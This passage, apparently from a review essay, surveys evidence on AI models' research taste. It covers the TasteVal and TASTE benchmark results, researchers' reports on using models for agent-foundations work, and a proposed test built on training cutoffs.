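The strongest evidence so far of good research judgement in AI systems comes from experimental work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing a model's training data. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a second model carries it out, and the first decides what to try next, which separates the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing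 on one chip, and took the best attempt at each problem.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. At the average rate, a result that took an expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

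However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance and picked ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. Their test therefore doesn't cover how well a model chooses a question, which they count as part of research taste. It also doesn't test whether a model can tell a good definition from a bad one.

Models did much less well on a test that gave them no feedback. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, and most models did little better than chance. The estimated figure for human researchers was 77 per cent. To get preferences this consistent, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only strongly held preferences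 between proposals with clearly different scores.

TASTE comes closer than TasteVal to testing the skill that conceptual research needs, but its proposals were for experiments, and it measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points. Still, the models did well on the test where they could learn from results and badly on the one where they had to judge ideas before anyone had tried them, as one would expect from Carlsmith's account.

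Theorists' own reports are consistent with this. In March 2026, a LessWrong user called Valentine started a thread titled *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. Wentworth answered that Lorell tried to give work to language models at least once a day. He said the models were best at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of these into a technical proof. On anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. When someone later asked about Fable and Sol, the team was still testing them and had found them better mainly at things that earlier models already did fairly well.

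This is one team's impression, and most of it predates the year's main mathematical results. By October, AI was doing a larger share of the mathematics in at least one project. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), written under Ngo's mentorship, studies self-sabotage by modeling a decision as a game between a person's present and future selves. Game theorists often test a strategy by asking whether a player could gain by changing a single move. The post varies this test to define new kinds of equilibrium. A note at the top discloses "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics. Even if every theorem is correct, readers have to decide whether the new equilibria describe real self-sabotage.

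Researchers could test conceptual judgement more directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved only after the systems' training data ends. In agent foundations, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2016, give it the published conditions for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and see whether it proposed anything as good as the logical induction criterion. Training such a model would be expensive, but researchers could compare its answer with one they already know is good.
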